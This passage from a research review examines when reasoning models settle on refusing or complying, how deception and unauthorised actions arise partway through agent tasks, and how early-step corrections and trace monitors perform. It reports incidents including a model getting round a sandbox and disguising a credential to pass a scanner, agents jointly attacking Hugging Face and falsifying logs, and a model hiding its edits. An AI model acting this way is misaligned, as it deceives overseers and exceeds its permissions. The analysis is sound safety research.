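The left-hand side of the U is harder to relate to the cliff. *J* uses the difference at each position separately, so the difference at the start may lie in a different direction from the one at the end, and the cliff probe, trained only at the end, could miss it. Training a probe at the first thinking token and testing it at the last would show whether the two signals are the same, but neither paper reports this test.

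The prompts also differed, since the June team's were deliberately difficult, while the cliff probe was trained on openly harmful requests and ordinary conversation. The June team also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt, and these predicted the outcome poorly except near the end. The difference between refusal and compliance therefore seems clearest when the model is about to start a new kind of text, either the trace or the answer.

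### What trace length does

In the cliff study, researchers stopped traces early, inserted the closing tokens and made the model answer at once. The refusal score fell less than it did after full traces, and the model refused more often. Since the closing tokens were present every time, they cannot account for the full drop alone, and something in the longer trace must have contributed to it.

This agrees with the June team's finding that most models complied more often when allowed more of their thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) also reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken a model's internal refusal signal.

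However, longer thinking does not always weaken refusal. GPT-OSS-20B refused more often with more thinking, and Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the trace can reinforce a refusal in the distilled Llama-8B model. They studied requests that the model refused, so the traces had probably already led towards refusal, whereas the aim of the cliff study was to explain harmful answers. A trace may strengthen or weaken a refusal depending on what it contains, in which case length alone would be a poor guide to safety.

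### A drop at the other end of the trace

No independent group appears to have repeated the cliff measurement. The nearest thing to a challenge is in *First Token Matters*, where Yang and colleagues report a drop at the first token of thinking for three of the same distilled DeepSeek models.

They used a different measure, projecting the reasoning models' activations onto refusal directions taken from related chat models and averaging the result over all layers. For harmful prompts, the reasoning and chat models' scores were partly similar while the models read the prompt, then diverged at the first generated token. Relative to the average size of the scores involved, the gap widened by 189% for the Llama-8B model, 100% for the Qwen-14B model and 20% for the Qwen-7B model.

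The Llama model's score also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, so some of its large fall may reflect the start of thinking. These models usually open with a word like "Okay" even when they go on to refuse, so a low refusal signal at the first token doesn't rule out a later refusal.

Both drops could be real. The signal might fall when thinking begins, recover as the model considers the request, and fall again when thinking ends. The gradual rise before the plateau in the cliff study fits this sequence, and averaging traces of different lengths could hide a one-token dip. Tracking both measures through the same traces would show whether both drops occur.

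### What a late loss means for the decision claim

The outcome may be decided well before the refusal signal drops at the end of the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first few sentences of the trace settled the outcome for most of the contested prompts they tested on the distilled Llama-8B model. If the late drop occurs on such prompts, it probably follows from what the model wrote much earlier, and the outcome would have been predictable long before the drop.

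The decision claim can therefore still hold as a claim about prediction, despite the refusal cliff. But an early signal of refusal does not guarantee a refusal, even when it is strong and lasts for most of the trace.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found the same gap in a medical model, using a method that puts the model's internal states into words. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 harmful requests it refused, and also the six it answered. Signs of refusal appeared at the output stage for all 14 refused requests and none of the six. The sample is small, but it suggests that concern about a request is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse it.

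The training data may explain why the June team's probe predicted outcomes from the first thinking token, while the cliff probe gave high scores to models that went on to comply. The June team's probe learned from harmful prompts that the model refused and others that it answered. The cliff probe's training data contained no harmful prompts that the model had answered, so it had no examples of a model recognising harm and helping anyway.

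## Deception and unauthorised action that begin partway through a task

A model can also go wrong on a request that it has no reason to refuse. For example, if an agent is asked to download and summarise a report and the download fails, it may say so, or it may invent a summary and present it as real. In several serious failures that AI developers disclosed in 2026, the model similarly took on a legitimate task, met an obstacle, and then did something deceptive or unauthorised.

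### When there is nothing to refuse

The opening-token account came from experiments on requests that a model should refuse. It makes no prediction about legitimate requests, for reasons that take four steps to set out:

1. The account concerns the choice between refusing and complying.
2. On a legitimate request, complying is the right choice. A run (everything an agent does on one task) should open with the model taking on the task, whether it stays honest or ends in a fabrication.
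3. The choice that separates safe runs from unsafe ones therefore comes later, for example when the agent either reports the failed download or hides it.
4. Often that choice could not have come earlier, because the prompt does not contain the fact that creates it.

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post on diagnosing misbehaviour in models, illustrates the fourth step with a test in which a model has to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's documents, the model learns from a legal review that the main client uses the product to watch and target a whole population. It can decide whether to disclose this only after reading the review. In some runs it adds the concern to the email, in some it refuses to continue, and in others it just improves the email.

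This leaves most of the account untested on legitimate tasks, but does not show that it is false. The control claim is a partial exception. If a correct start were enough to keep the rest of a run safe, legitimate tasks should rarely go wrong, because they start correctly without any help. Failures partway through such tasks count against this broad reading of the claim. Qi and colleagues did not propose that reading, but anyone who treats a clean opening as assurance about a whole run relies on it.

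A narrower version of the account might still hold. An agent thinks, calls a tool, reads the result and thinks again, so its reasoning has a new opening after every result. The first sentences after a failed download, possibly hours into a run, might settle whether the agent admits the failure. The study by Jia and colleagues gives this some support, since most of the variation in whether Qwen3-8B obeyed a planted instruction was already fixed when the model read the instruction.

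### Whether a disposition to deceive shows at the start

One objection is that a model might have a standing tendency to deceive, which its activations could reveal before any obstacle appears. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes on distilled DeepSeek models distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy. That result doesn't show how early the signal appears.

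How much a probe could read at the start depends on how much of the cause is present there. Let *s* be the model's state when it begins and *o* something it observes later, such as a tool result. The chance of deception given the starting state is an average over everything the model might observe:

$$P(\text{deceive} \mid s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\, P(\text{deceive} \mid s, o)$$

Suppose an agent invents a result in 40% of the runs where a download fails, and in no other runs. If a quarter of downloads fail and nothing in the prompt hints at which, every run starts with the same 10% risk of deception. A perfect reading of the starting state would recover that 10%, but would predict which runs end in deception with an AUROC of only 0.5. Once the download has succeeded or failed, the AUROC rises to about 0.92, although the agent's tendency to deceive has not changed.

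Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tracked such a signal through agents' runs. They gave Qwen3-14B up to 30 turns on tasks that included an obstacle, such as a broken tool, a file without the needed information or a target file that did not exist. They used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs. In each run they identified the decisive step, where the agent's behaviour first revealed the outcome, and used only activations from before it.

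Their detector averages the activations over the steps it may see and compares the result *G* with stored examples of honest runs, $R_H$, and deceptive ones, $R_D$:

$$\text{score}(G) = \mathrm{MMD}^2(\{G\}, R_H) - \mathrm{MMD}^2(\{G\}, R_D)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of examples are. Here, a neural network first learns to separate honest runs from deceptive ones, and MMD is then measured on its output. A high score means the run looks more like the deceptive examples.

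The detectors had an AUROC of 0.89 with every step before the decisive one, and 0.90 when the researchers left out the last seven of those steps. The researchers then applied the trained detectors from the beginning of each run, adding one step at a time. The average AUROC was 0.51 after the first step, which is close to chance, and 0.80 after ten.

Every run contained an obstacle, so the detectors could not succeed just by identifying one. The agent always chose its most probable next token, which removes nearly all randomness from its behaviour, so the prompt and the tool results together must have determined the outcome. The detectors still could not predict that outcome from the first step.

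That is good evidence against a strong early signal, with two reservations. First, the researchers trained the detectors on averages over longer stretches of each run, and a detector trained on the first step alone might find something that these missed. The June study of refusal trained its probe at the first thinking token. Second, only runs with at least ten steps before the decisive one can contribute to the ten-step figure, so some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks the researchers scored. The same problem affects the comparison between 0.89 and 0.90.

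Li, Guo and colleagues also steered the activations towards honesty in the 264 test runs that their detector flagged. Of the 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. Without a comparison against steering in a random direction, it is hard to say how much of this effect is specific to honesty.

The signal can also weaken as reasoning proceeds. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studied a model that reasons in six successive activation vectors instead of words. The model was trained with one trigger that activates misaligned reasoning and another that lets that reasoning affect the output. When only the first trigger was present, a probe missed 113 of 1,000 cases at the first vector and 437 at the sixth, while correctly identifying about 91% of ordinary cases throughout. The paper describes this as planning followed by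 suppression.

Here the cause of the misaligned reasoning was in the prompt, and the signal was clearest at the start. In the agent tasks, the agent often had to discover the obstacle, and the signal grew during the run. Two studies with such different models and detectors can't establish a rule, but both fit the idea that a probe can detect a disposition to deceive once something in the context has triggered it.

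Even when the prompt contains the whole temptation to deceive, a model's first inclination may change as it reasons. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up, such as a raise they would lose by crediting a colleague's work. When the models had to answer at once, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and reasoning first generally made them more honest.

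The researchers also made Gemma-3-4B give an answer after every sentence of reasoning, using dilemmas where its immediate answer differed from its final one and balancing the two directions of change. Stretches of deceptive answers were shorter than stretches of honest ones and more likely to flip. A model could therefore move from deception to honesty, or the reverse, as it reasoned. However, most of the models had no special training in reasoning, and they were recommending a deceptive act to someone else.

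### What came before the first bad step

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested for covert actions across 26 evaluations unlike the training data. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents during internal use and testing. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* examines an agent built from an official tutorial, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports cases from Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

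The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Source | Task | What came before the first bad step | Location given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Answer chemistry questions | The model found a document saying that a model with too high a score would not be deployed | Event |
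| OpenAI, first incident | Improve a method for training a small language model | The sandbox, a restricted environment, blocked an upload | About an hour of attempts |
| OpenAI, second incident | Solve a set problem | The model noticed that other systems had successful private solutions | Order of events |
| METR | Exploit one specified flaw in a test program | The agent often had a task that was impossible by the permitted route | Reconstructed clock time |
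| *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* | Follow a fixed rule while using tools | A tool gave an unexpected response | Event |
| Transformer | Estimate a number | The model came across the answer in a database that it was not supposed to read | Event |

These accounts locate the failure by event or clock time, so they are not directly comparable with measurements by sentence or token. The cases are also selected, because the chemistry test deliberately tempted the model and incidents attract attention when something goes wrong. They show that a failure can begin when a model discovers something, but not how often such discoveries lead to failure.

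In the anti-scheming tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after it was trained to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Some of the drop may come from o3 recognising that it was in a test, since the researchers found that such awareness itself reduced covert actions. The rates count whole runs, so they don't show whether the training changes how the model starts or how it responds when the temptation appears.

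In the first incident OpenAI describes, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to a public GitHub page. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way round the sandbox, and made the submission. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. This was an unauthorised action, but nothing in the account suggests that the model planned to deceive anyone.

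In the second incident, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover the private solutions, so the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. This makes the first bad step hard to identify.

A later choice can change the meaning of an earlier step. According to *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article about the models' system cards, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund in a simulated vending business, then debated internally whether to pay the $3.50. The promise may have been sincere when the model made it.

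OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training a model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. A model may therefore understand a constraint correctly at first and forget it later, and checking only the start of the run would not reveal this.

### How the Hugging Face agents reasoned

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its test programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw reasoning.

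The attack on Hugging Face came after several smaller unauthorised steps. The agent that started the main board had known for about seven hours that it could leave entries in a shared store of software packages. After concluding that its own task was impossible, it used those entries to ask other agents for help. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark checks for. They then looked for ways to make those answers appear legitimate, which led to the attack a little over two days after the first message.

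What an agent encountered seems to have mattered more than how long it had spent on its task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, and agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. An observer who checked how each agent began its task would have learned little about whether it would join, because the board was not part of the task.

Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles self-jailbreaking, except that the agent is justifying its own plan instead of a user's request. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Others limited what they did, though ethical concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour much. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which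 an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents tried to.

An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the benchmark's scorer or access to it, 21 wanted to help other agents, and 25 had received a direct assignment. These figures are rough. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

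### Open plans and misleading traces

Deception in a reasoning trace can mean two things. The trace may contain a plan to deceive someone else, which anyone who reads the trace can discover. Or the trace may itself mislead its reader, in which case the first deceptive sentence may be hard to find or may not exist.

In *Thought Crime* (June 2025), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, on harmful behaviour in narrow subjects with thinking switched off. When they switched thinking back on, the models were deceptive on a much wider range of questions. Some reasoning traces contained open plans to deceive, such as "I'll trick the user". Others contained innocent-sounding arguments for dangerous advice, such as the claim that taking five sleeping pills at once is safe. Monitors that read the traces often missed these arguments.

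Chua and colleagues classified what the traces contained, which does not show where in a trace the deception began. But fine-tuning had given these models the tendency to deceive before they received any question, so the models would be a good place to look for an early signal.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly planned openly in their reasoning. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some of it in small tests. The reasoning beside the falsified entries was still candid. The agents wanted to fool an automated check that OpenAI was not actually running, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans.

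In a case of the other kind, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, removed the evidence, and described the removal as innocent tidying. The publication Transformer reports that a tool that translates the model's activations into words labelled the removal a "cleanup to avoid detection". Traces can disguise concealment even more subtly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) contrasts a trace that openly plans a cover story with one that presents concealment as offering "a different perspective".

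Some traces fit neither description. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Such a trace may accurately record biased reasoning, with no plan to deceive. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, however, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it thinks, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating.

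Yuan and colleagues cut off a set of Gemma 27B traces just before each revealed a decision, then had Gemini 3 Flash predict whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. Gemini was right about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. Yuan and colleagues call the second figure no better than chance, but random guessing would also have wrongly predicted deception for many of the traces that ended in honesty, and Gemini rarely did. In a balanced set of traces, its predictions of deception would be right about 95% of the time, while its predictions of honesty would be wrong about a third of the time, even after nearly 1,000 words of reasoning.

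## Whether correcting the first steps protects the rest of the trace

Several proposed defences act only during the first steps of a model's reasoning, although an agent can start a legitimate task well and go wrong hours later. These defences depend on the control claim, that correcting the start is enough to keep the rest safe. Methods that intervene later test the recovery claim, that a model does not return to a refusal after a bad start. In tests on harmful requests, early corrections often hold for the rest of the trace, and some models will refuse even thousands of tokens into a harmful answer if something prompts them to. But many of these corrections also make models refuse harmless requests.

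### Eight tokens at the start of thinking

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models to begin their traces with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. On harmful prompts, the models trained only on this eight-token primer, with no examples of what to write after it. This kept training short, at 4.1 minutes for the distilled DeepSeek model based on Qwen-7B and 1.5 minutes for the one based on Llama-8B.

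The primer cut the Llama model's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 37.3 to 0, and the Qwen model's from 49.2 to 10.4. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, but still cut the Llama model's ASR from 95.0% to 26.3%. On 500 mathematics problems, the Qwen model did about as well as before, but the Llama model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.0%.

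The trained models also used the primer to correct themselves later in the trace, so they are not a clean test of the control claim. The Llama model wrote it 1.7 times per response on StrongREJECT and more than eight times under PAIR. An untrained version of SAFEPATH is a better test because it inserts the primer at the start of an ordinary model's trace and then lets the model continue. This lowered the Llama model's score from 37.3 to 9.8 on StrongREJECT, but only from 36.2 to 20.7 on BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts.

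Jeung and colleagues also tried putting a similar reminder at the end of the thinking. The Qwen model's harmfulness score was then 30 points higher than with the primer at the start. That puts it at about 45, only slightly better than the 49.2 with no reminder. The wording was slightly different, and a reminder at the end leaves the model little room to think about it. Still, the result fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that distilled models usually settle on a response to contested prompts within a few sentences.

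Blunter openings had a stronger effect, including on harmless requests. Training the Llama model to begin with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" lowered its BeaverTails score to 2.0, compared with 7.7 for the usual primer, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems to 75.8%. With "I think it's a harmful request", accuracy fell to 47.6%. In one printed example, models trained on these openings applied them to a problem about exchange rates and did not solve it. The opening clearly has a strong influence on what follows, but a safety opening helps only if the model uses it on the right prompts.

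### Checking the first few steps

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, correct a trace only when it starts to go wrong. Their method, SafeThink, works on reasoning models that accept images as well as text:

1. The model proposes the next step of its reasoning.
2. A guard model scores the trace so far, including the new step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
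3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays.
4. If the score is below 0, the software discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

GPT-4 suggested the candidate phrases after reading unsafe traces. The researchers wanted a phrase *s* that made a safe next step likely while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. Among the phrases that were effective enough at a point *x′* in the trace, they looked for

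$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x', s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

Phrases that only told the model to think again did not work. The phrase had to mention safety.

SafeThink reduced the attack success rate against one model, R1-Onevision, from 69.1% to 5.7% on a benchmark of attacks that use images. The measure is strict, because an attack counted as successful if any of three responses had harmful content in either the trace or the answer. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test barely changed, falling from 65.2% to 65.0% in one case.

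To find out how long the corrections had to continue, Ghosal and colleagues allowed them only in the first *m* steps. After that, the unmodified model π wrote everything else. If $\pi^{(m)}$ is the corrected process that produces the first *m* steps, the chance of harm in a single response is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{\le m} \sim \pi^{(m)}}\big[P_\pi(\text{harm} \mid x, z_{\le m})\big]$$

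The method changes only which beginnings $z_{\le m}$ occur. If harm becomes rare, the model must usually stay safe on its own after a corrected beginning, which is the control claim. In the three tested pairings of model and benchmark, ASR fell steeply and reached the safe range within three steps, often within two.

This is the best direct evidence for the control claim in reasoning traces, but it supports a claim about the first few steps rather than the first few tokens. On the same kind of model, the untrained SAFEPATH primer reduced average ASR only from 44.0% to 31.8%, compared with 5.3% for SafeThink. A good opening may not be enough, as in one printed trace where, after the primer, the model notes that the user wants to hide malicious code in an ordinary-looking file and then starts working out which file type to use.

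Three steps may also make up a large part of these traces. The models took about 7 to 9 seconds to respond on average, which suggests the traces were hundreds of tokens long rather than many thousands. And the researchers chose their phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, so it might work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

In the study, at points where a jailbreak had taken effect, sampling up to 20 possible next steps produced none that the guard model classified as safe. After the inserted phrase, two samples were enough to produce a safe step.

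### Recovery later in a response

Qi and colleagues had earlier tried to train chat models to recover without help, using examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested how far this protection extends. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and prefilled other models' replies with the first part of these answers. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused in 47–61%. Recovery training therefore helps well beyond the first few tokens, though its protection weakened steadily as the prefill grew.

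Zhang and colleagues propose a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the assistant header, the fixed tokens that chat software places between the user's prompt and the model's reply. In one version, the software pauses every 100 tokens, copies the conversation, inserts the header again in the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it and stops the original response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

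Inserting the header after harmful text may work because safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after the header. The model gets another chance to begin a reply, now with the harmful text in its context. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill, but more than 95% of the time when the header was inserted, even after 500 tokens.

A second version uses a probe to read the activations at the inserted header, so the model does not have to write anything. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. It was over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations and still detected nearly all harmful prefills at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

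Immediately after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped, probably because many of the prompts were jailbreaks that hid their purpose. As the text grew, the activations became much easier to separate, but only at the inserted header. At the last ordinary token of the response they became harder to separate, perhaps because those activations mostly concern what to write next.

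The recovery claim seems right about what models do when uninterrupted, but wrong if it means they can no longer recognise the harm. The method works by creating new openings in the middle of a response, so it depends on the same feature of safety training that the opening-token account describes.

These results are harder to apply to reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues tested a distilled DeepSeek model, in which the inserted header produced refusals less reliably, though the probe still worked. But the prefills came from another model and were unmistakably harmful. A trace in which a model gradually reasons its way to helping gives weaker evidence of harm. Like the probe in the refusal cliff study, this one may detect harmful content rather than an inclination to refuse.

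### A decision before the answer

Ma and colleagues found that ShallowDefend training mostly affects an assessment stage that leads up to an explicit decision, not just the first few tokens. When they trained Qwen3-8B, this assessment came after the model's own thinking, so the correction acts at the start of the answer, close to where the refusal cliff appears.

The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. During training, the model gets a reward if it writes a reply and its last decision is correct, meaning "REFUSE" for an attack and "COMPLY" for a harmless conversation. With this training, Qwen3-8B's average share of safe replies on five sets of attacks rose from 46.1% to 93.4%. Asking the model for an assessment and a decision without training it raised the share to 71.8%.

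Ma and colleagues then overwrote the decision in 104 attacks, forcing the model to write either "REFUSE" or "COMPLY". After a forced "REFUSE", even the untrained versions of their Llama and Qwen models gave a safe reply every time. After a forced "COMPLY", the untrained versions usually gave harmful replies, but the trained ones remained much safer. The decision therefore strongly affects the reply, and training also made the reply itself safer.

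However, a model could still give a harmful reply after a correct decision. In another test, the researchers forced a refusal and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model weakened more gradually, but with longer prefills the trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version. An ordinary user could not prefill the model's reply, but the experiment shows that a model can abandon even an explicit decision to refuse.

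### What the corrections cost

All these methods can reduce harmful answers, but so can refusing every request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compared nine defences on four reasoning models, using the deliberately difficult prompts from its earlier experiments. Three insert text or checks while the model is thinking, and six involve further training. None of the 36 combinations of defence and model reduced both the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR).

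The table gives results for the untrained version of SAFEPATH on all four models and for ThinkSafe on three. ThinkSafe uses a refusal-style prompt to get safe traces from the model itself, keeps those a guard model classifies as safe, and fine-tunes the model on them along with helpful answers to harmless prompts. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, compare how many harmful answers each defence prevented with how many answers to harmless prompts it lost.

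| Defence | Model | ASR | ORR | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEPATH, untrained | Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 22% | 8% |
| SAFEPATH, untrained | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 57% | 35% |
| SAFEPATH, untrained | Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 33% | 54% |
| SAFEPATH, untrained | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 15% | 7% |
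| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 64% | 41% |
| ThinkSafe | Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 40.8% | 38.5% → 40.8% | 14% | 4% |
| ThinkSafe | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 18.8% | 44.9% → 52.3% | 29% | 13% |

If a defence just added refusals at random, the last two columns would be about equal. In six of the seven rows, the defence prevented a larger share of the harmful answers than of the harmless ones, so the new refusals tended to fall on the right prompts. But any model that can partly tell the two kinds of prompt apart could achieve this just by becoming more cautious. The exception was Phi-4-Reasoning with the primer, which refused 71.9% of the harmless prompts but only 68.1% of the harmful ones.

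The position of the intervention made little difference on Phi-4-Reasoning. One other defence checks every 32 tokens whether the text is harmful, and another inserts a reminder when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words. Both scored within about two points of SAFEPATH on each measure. For this model, raising safety at all may matter more than when it is raised.

The untrained primer did not seem to make models reconsider, either. Depending on the model, it reduced by 29% to 85% the number of swings between refusal and compliance that affected the outcome. This fits the control claim quite well, because the model follows the new start and changes course less often. But a model that follows its start this closely will also refuse a harmless request when the start is cautious.

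Further training could also make a model refuse less often. STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 safety traces from an outside source, cut GPT-OSS-20B's ORR from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about a safety policy, and the new traces may have weakened what it had learned.

### How the developers could reply

The comparison left out the trained version of SAFEPATH, which did considerably better than the untrained version in Jeung and colleagues' own tests. On the distilled Llama model, the trained version had a harm score of 7.7 on BeaverTails, compared with 20.7 for the untrained one. Mathematics scores mostly held up, but mathematics problems rarely look dangerous, so these scores are little evidence of how SAFEPATH handles harmless requests that do.

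The over-refusal rate (ORR) depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Without any added defence, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the prompts in one difficult over-refusal benchmark but only 7.9% in XSTest, a more standard one. An ORR of 49.1% on difficult prompts therefore does not predict the rate in everyday use, and is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

Some of the trained defences might also have done better with different settings. The June comparison used each method's published training settings for every model, but Ma and colleagues found that four existing methods made no noticeable difference on Qwen3-8B until the researchers changed the settings or data. Unsuitable settings could explain some of the poor results, especially on GPT-OSS-20B, but not those for the untrained primer.

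Methods that intervene only when they detect harm may have fewer drawbacks. After recovery training, Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0% before. Zhang and colleagues also report that inserting the header causes little over-refusal. Ghosal and colleagues could argue that SafeThink intervenes only when the guard model flags a trace, though its over-refusal would then depend on how often the guard model is wrong. The June study did not test any of these three methods.

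Ma and colleagues' own results support the criticism. Training Qwen3-8B with their method increased its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on a second benchmark. These increases are large, though Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest.

### Harm that is not there at the start

In nearly all of these tests, the harm is present from the beginning, in the request, an attached image or the conversation so far, so the model has enough information to decide correctly in its first few steps. Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples worked under the same condition. When refusal is the right response from the start, an early push towards it often lasts through the rest of the trace.

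When an agent's download fails an hour into a legitimate task, a primer written at the start can't have referred to that failure, and SafeThink would no longer be active if it worked only in the first three steps. Methods that keep checking would still be running, but a guard model or a probe trained on dangerous requests might not flag an invented summary of the report the agent failed to download.

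ShallowDefend's repeated assessments are closer to what such an agent would need, because the model could reassess the situation after every tool result. But the model can only decide to comply, refuse or redirect the user, and none of these amounts to admitting that the download failed. To test this directly, researchers could give agents the same task with a failed download, add a safety reminder either at the start or just after the failure, and compare how often the agents invent a summary.

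## Detecting harm across a whole reasoning trace

Some failures begin late in a trace that started safely, so the trace must be checked for as long as the model is working. Trace monitors do this using the text of the trace or the activations behind it. The best monitors catch most harmful traces but also raise many false alarms, partly because a long trace creates many chances for error.

### Choices in building a monitor

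Developers have to settle at least five things:

- What the monitor judges. It can score tokens, sentences or the whole trace at once. Small units help to locate the harm, but a sentence on its own can look more harmless or more alarming than it is.
- How much context it gets. This might include the prompt, the earlier reasoning, any images and the final answer.
- When it runs. A streaming monitor scores the trace as the model writes it, so it can stop harm early. A monitor that waits until the end has more evidence.
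- How it combines scores. If it judges a trace in pieces, it needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision.
- What an alarm does. It might stop the model, insert a safety reminder, block the answer, or send the trace to a stronger monitor or a person.

In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to judge the question, image, reasoning trace and answer together. In one of their examples, the trace explains how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, while the answer recommends calling a professional. A guard that doesn't receive the trace tends to accept this response, and one that doesn't receive the image can't reliably identify the box. Their guard reached an F1 score of 93.1% on their own test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught). However,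 a guard that needs the answer can't interrupt the reasoning that leads to it.

### False alarms in a 56-sentence trace

Take a harmless trace of 56 sentences, about the average length in *HarmThoughts*. Suppose a monitor judges each sentence separately, wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and raises an alarm if it flags any sentence at all. If its errors are independent and *p* is the error rate per sentence, the chance of a false alarm on a trace of *n* sentences is

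$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 43% of harmless 56-sentence traces. To keep the rate for whole traces to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.018% of harmless sentences, or one in 5,600.

The false-alarm rate rises with the length of the trace. If the monitor were tuned to flag 1% of harmless 56-sentence traces, it would flag about 16% of harmless 1,000-sentence traces, even with the same accuracy on each sentence. Results from short traces can therefore be a poor guide to long ones, and some agents' transcripts run to millions of tokens.

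Averaging the scores has the opposite problem. If one harmful sentence scores 100 and the other 55 score 0, the average is 1.8. In a trace of 1,000 sentences, it would be 0.1. An average would work well on most traces in HarmThoughts, where 69% of sentences have a harmful label. But a model that works out one dangerous detail and then refuses may write only one or two harmful sentences.

### Rules between these extremes

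A monitor can require more than one flag before raising an alarm. The table shows how often each of three rules would raise a false alarm on the same 56-sentence trace, again with an error rate of 1% per sentence. The last column assumes that errors cluster, with a 30% chance that the sentence after a false flag is also falsely flagged.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Least harm it can catch | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, clustered errors |
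|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag | One sentence | 43% | 33% |
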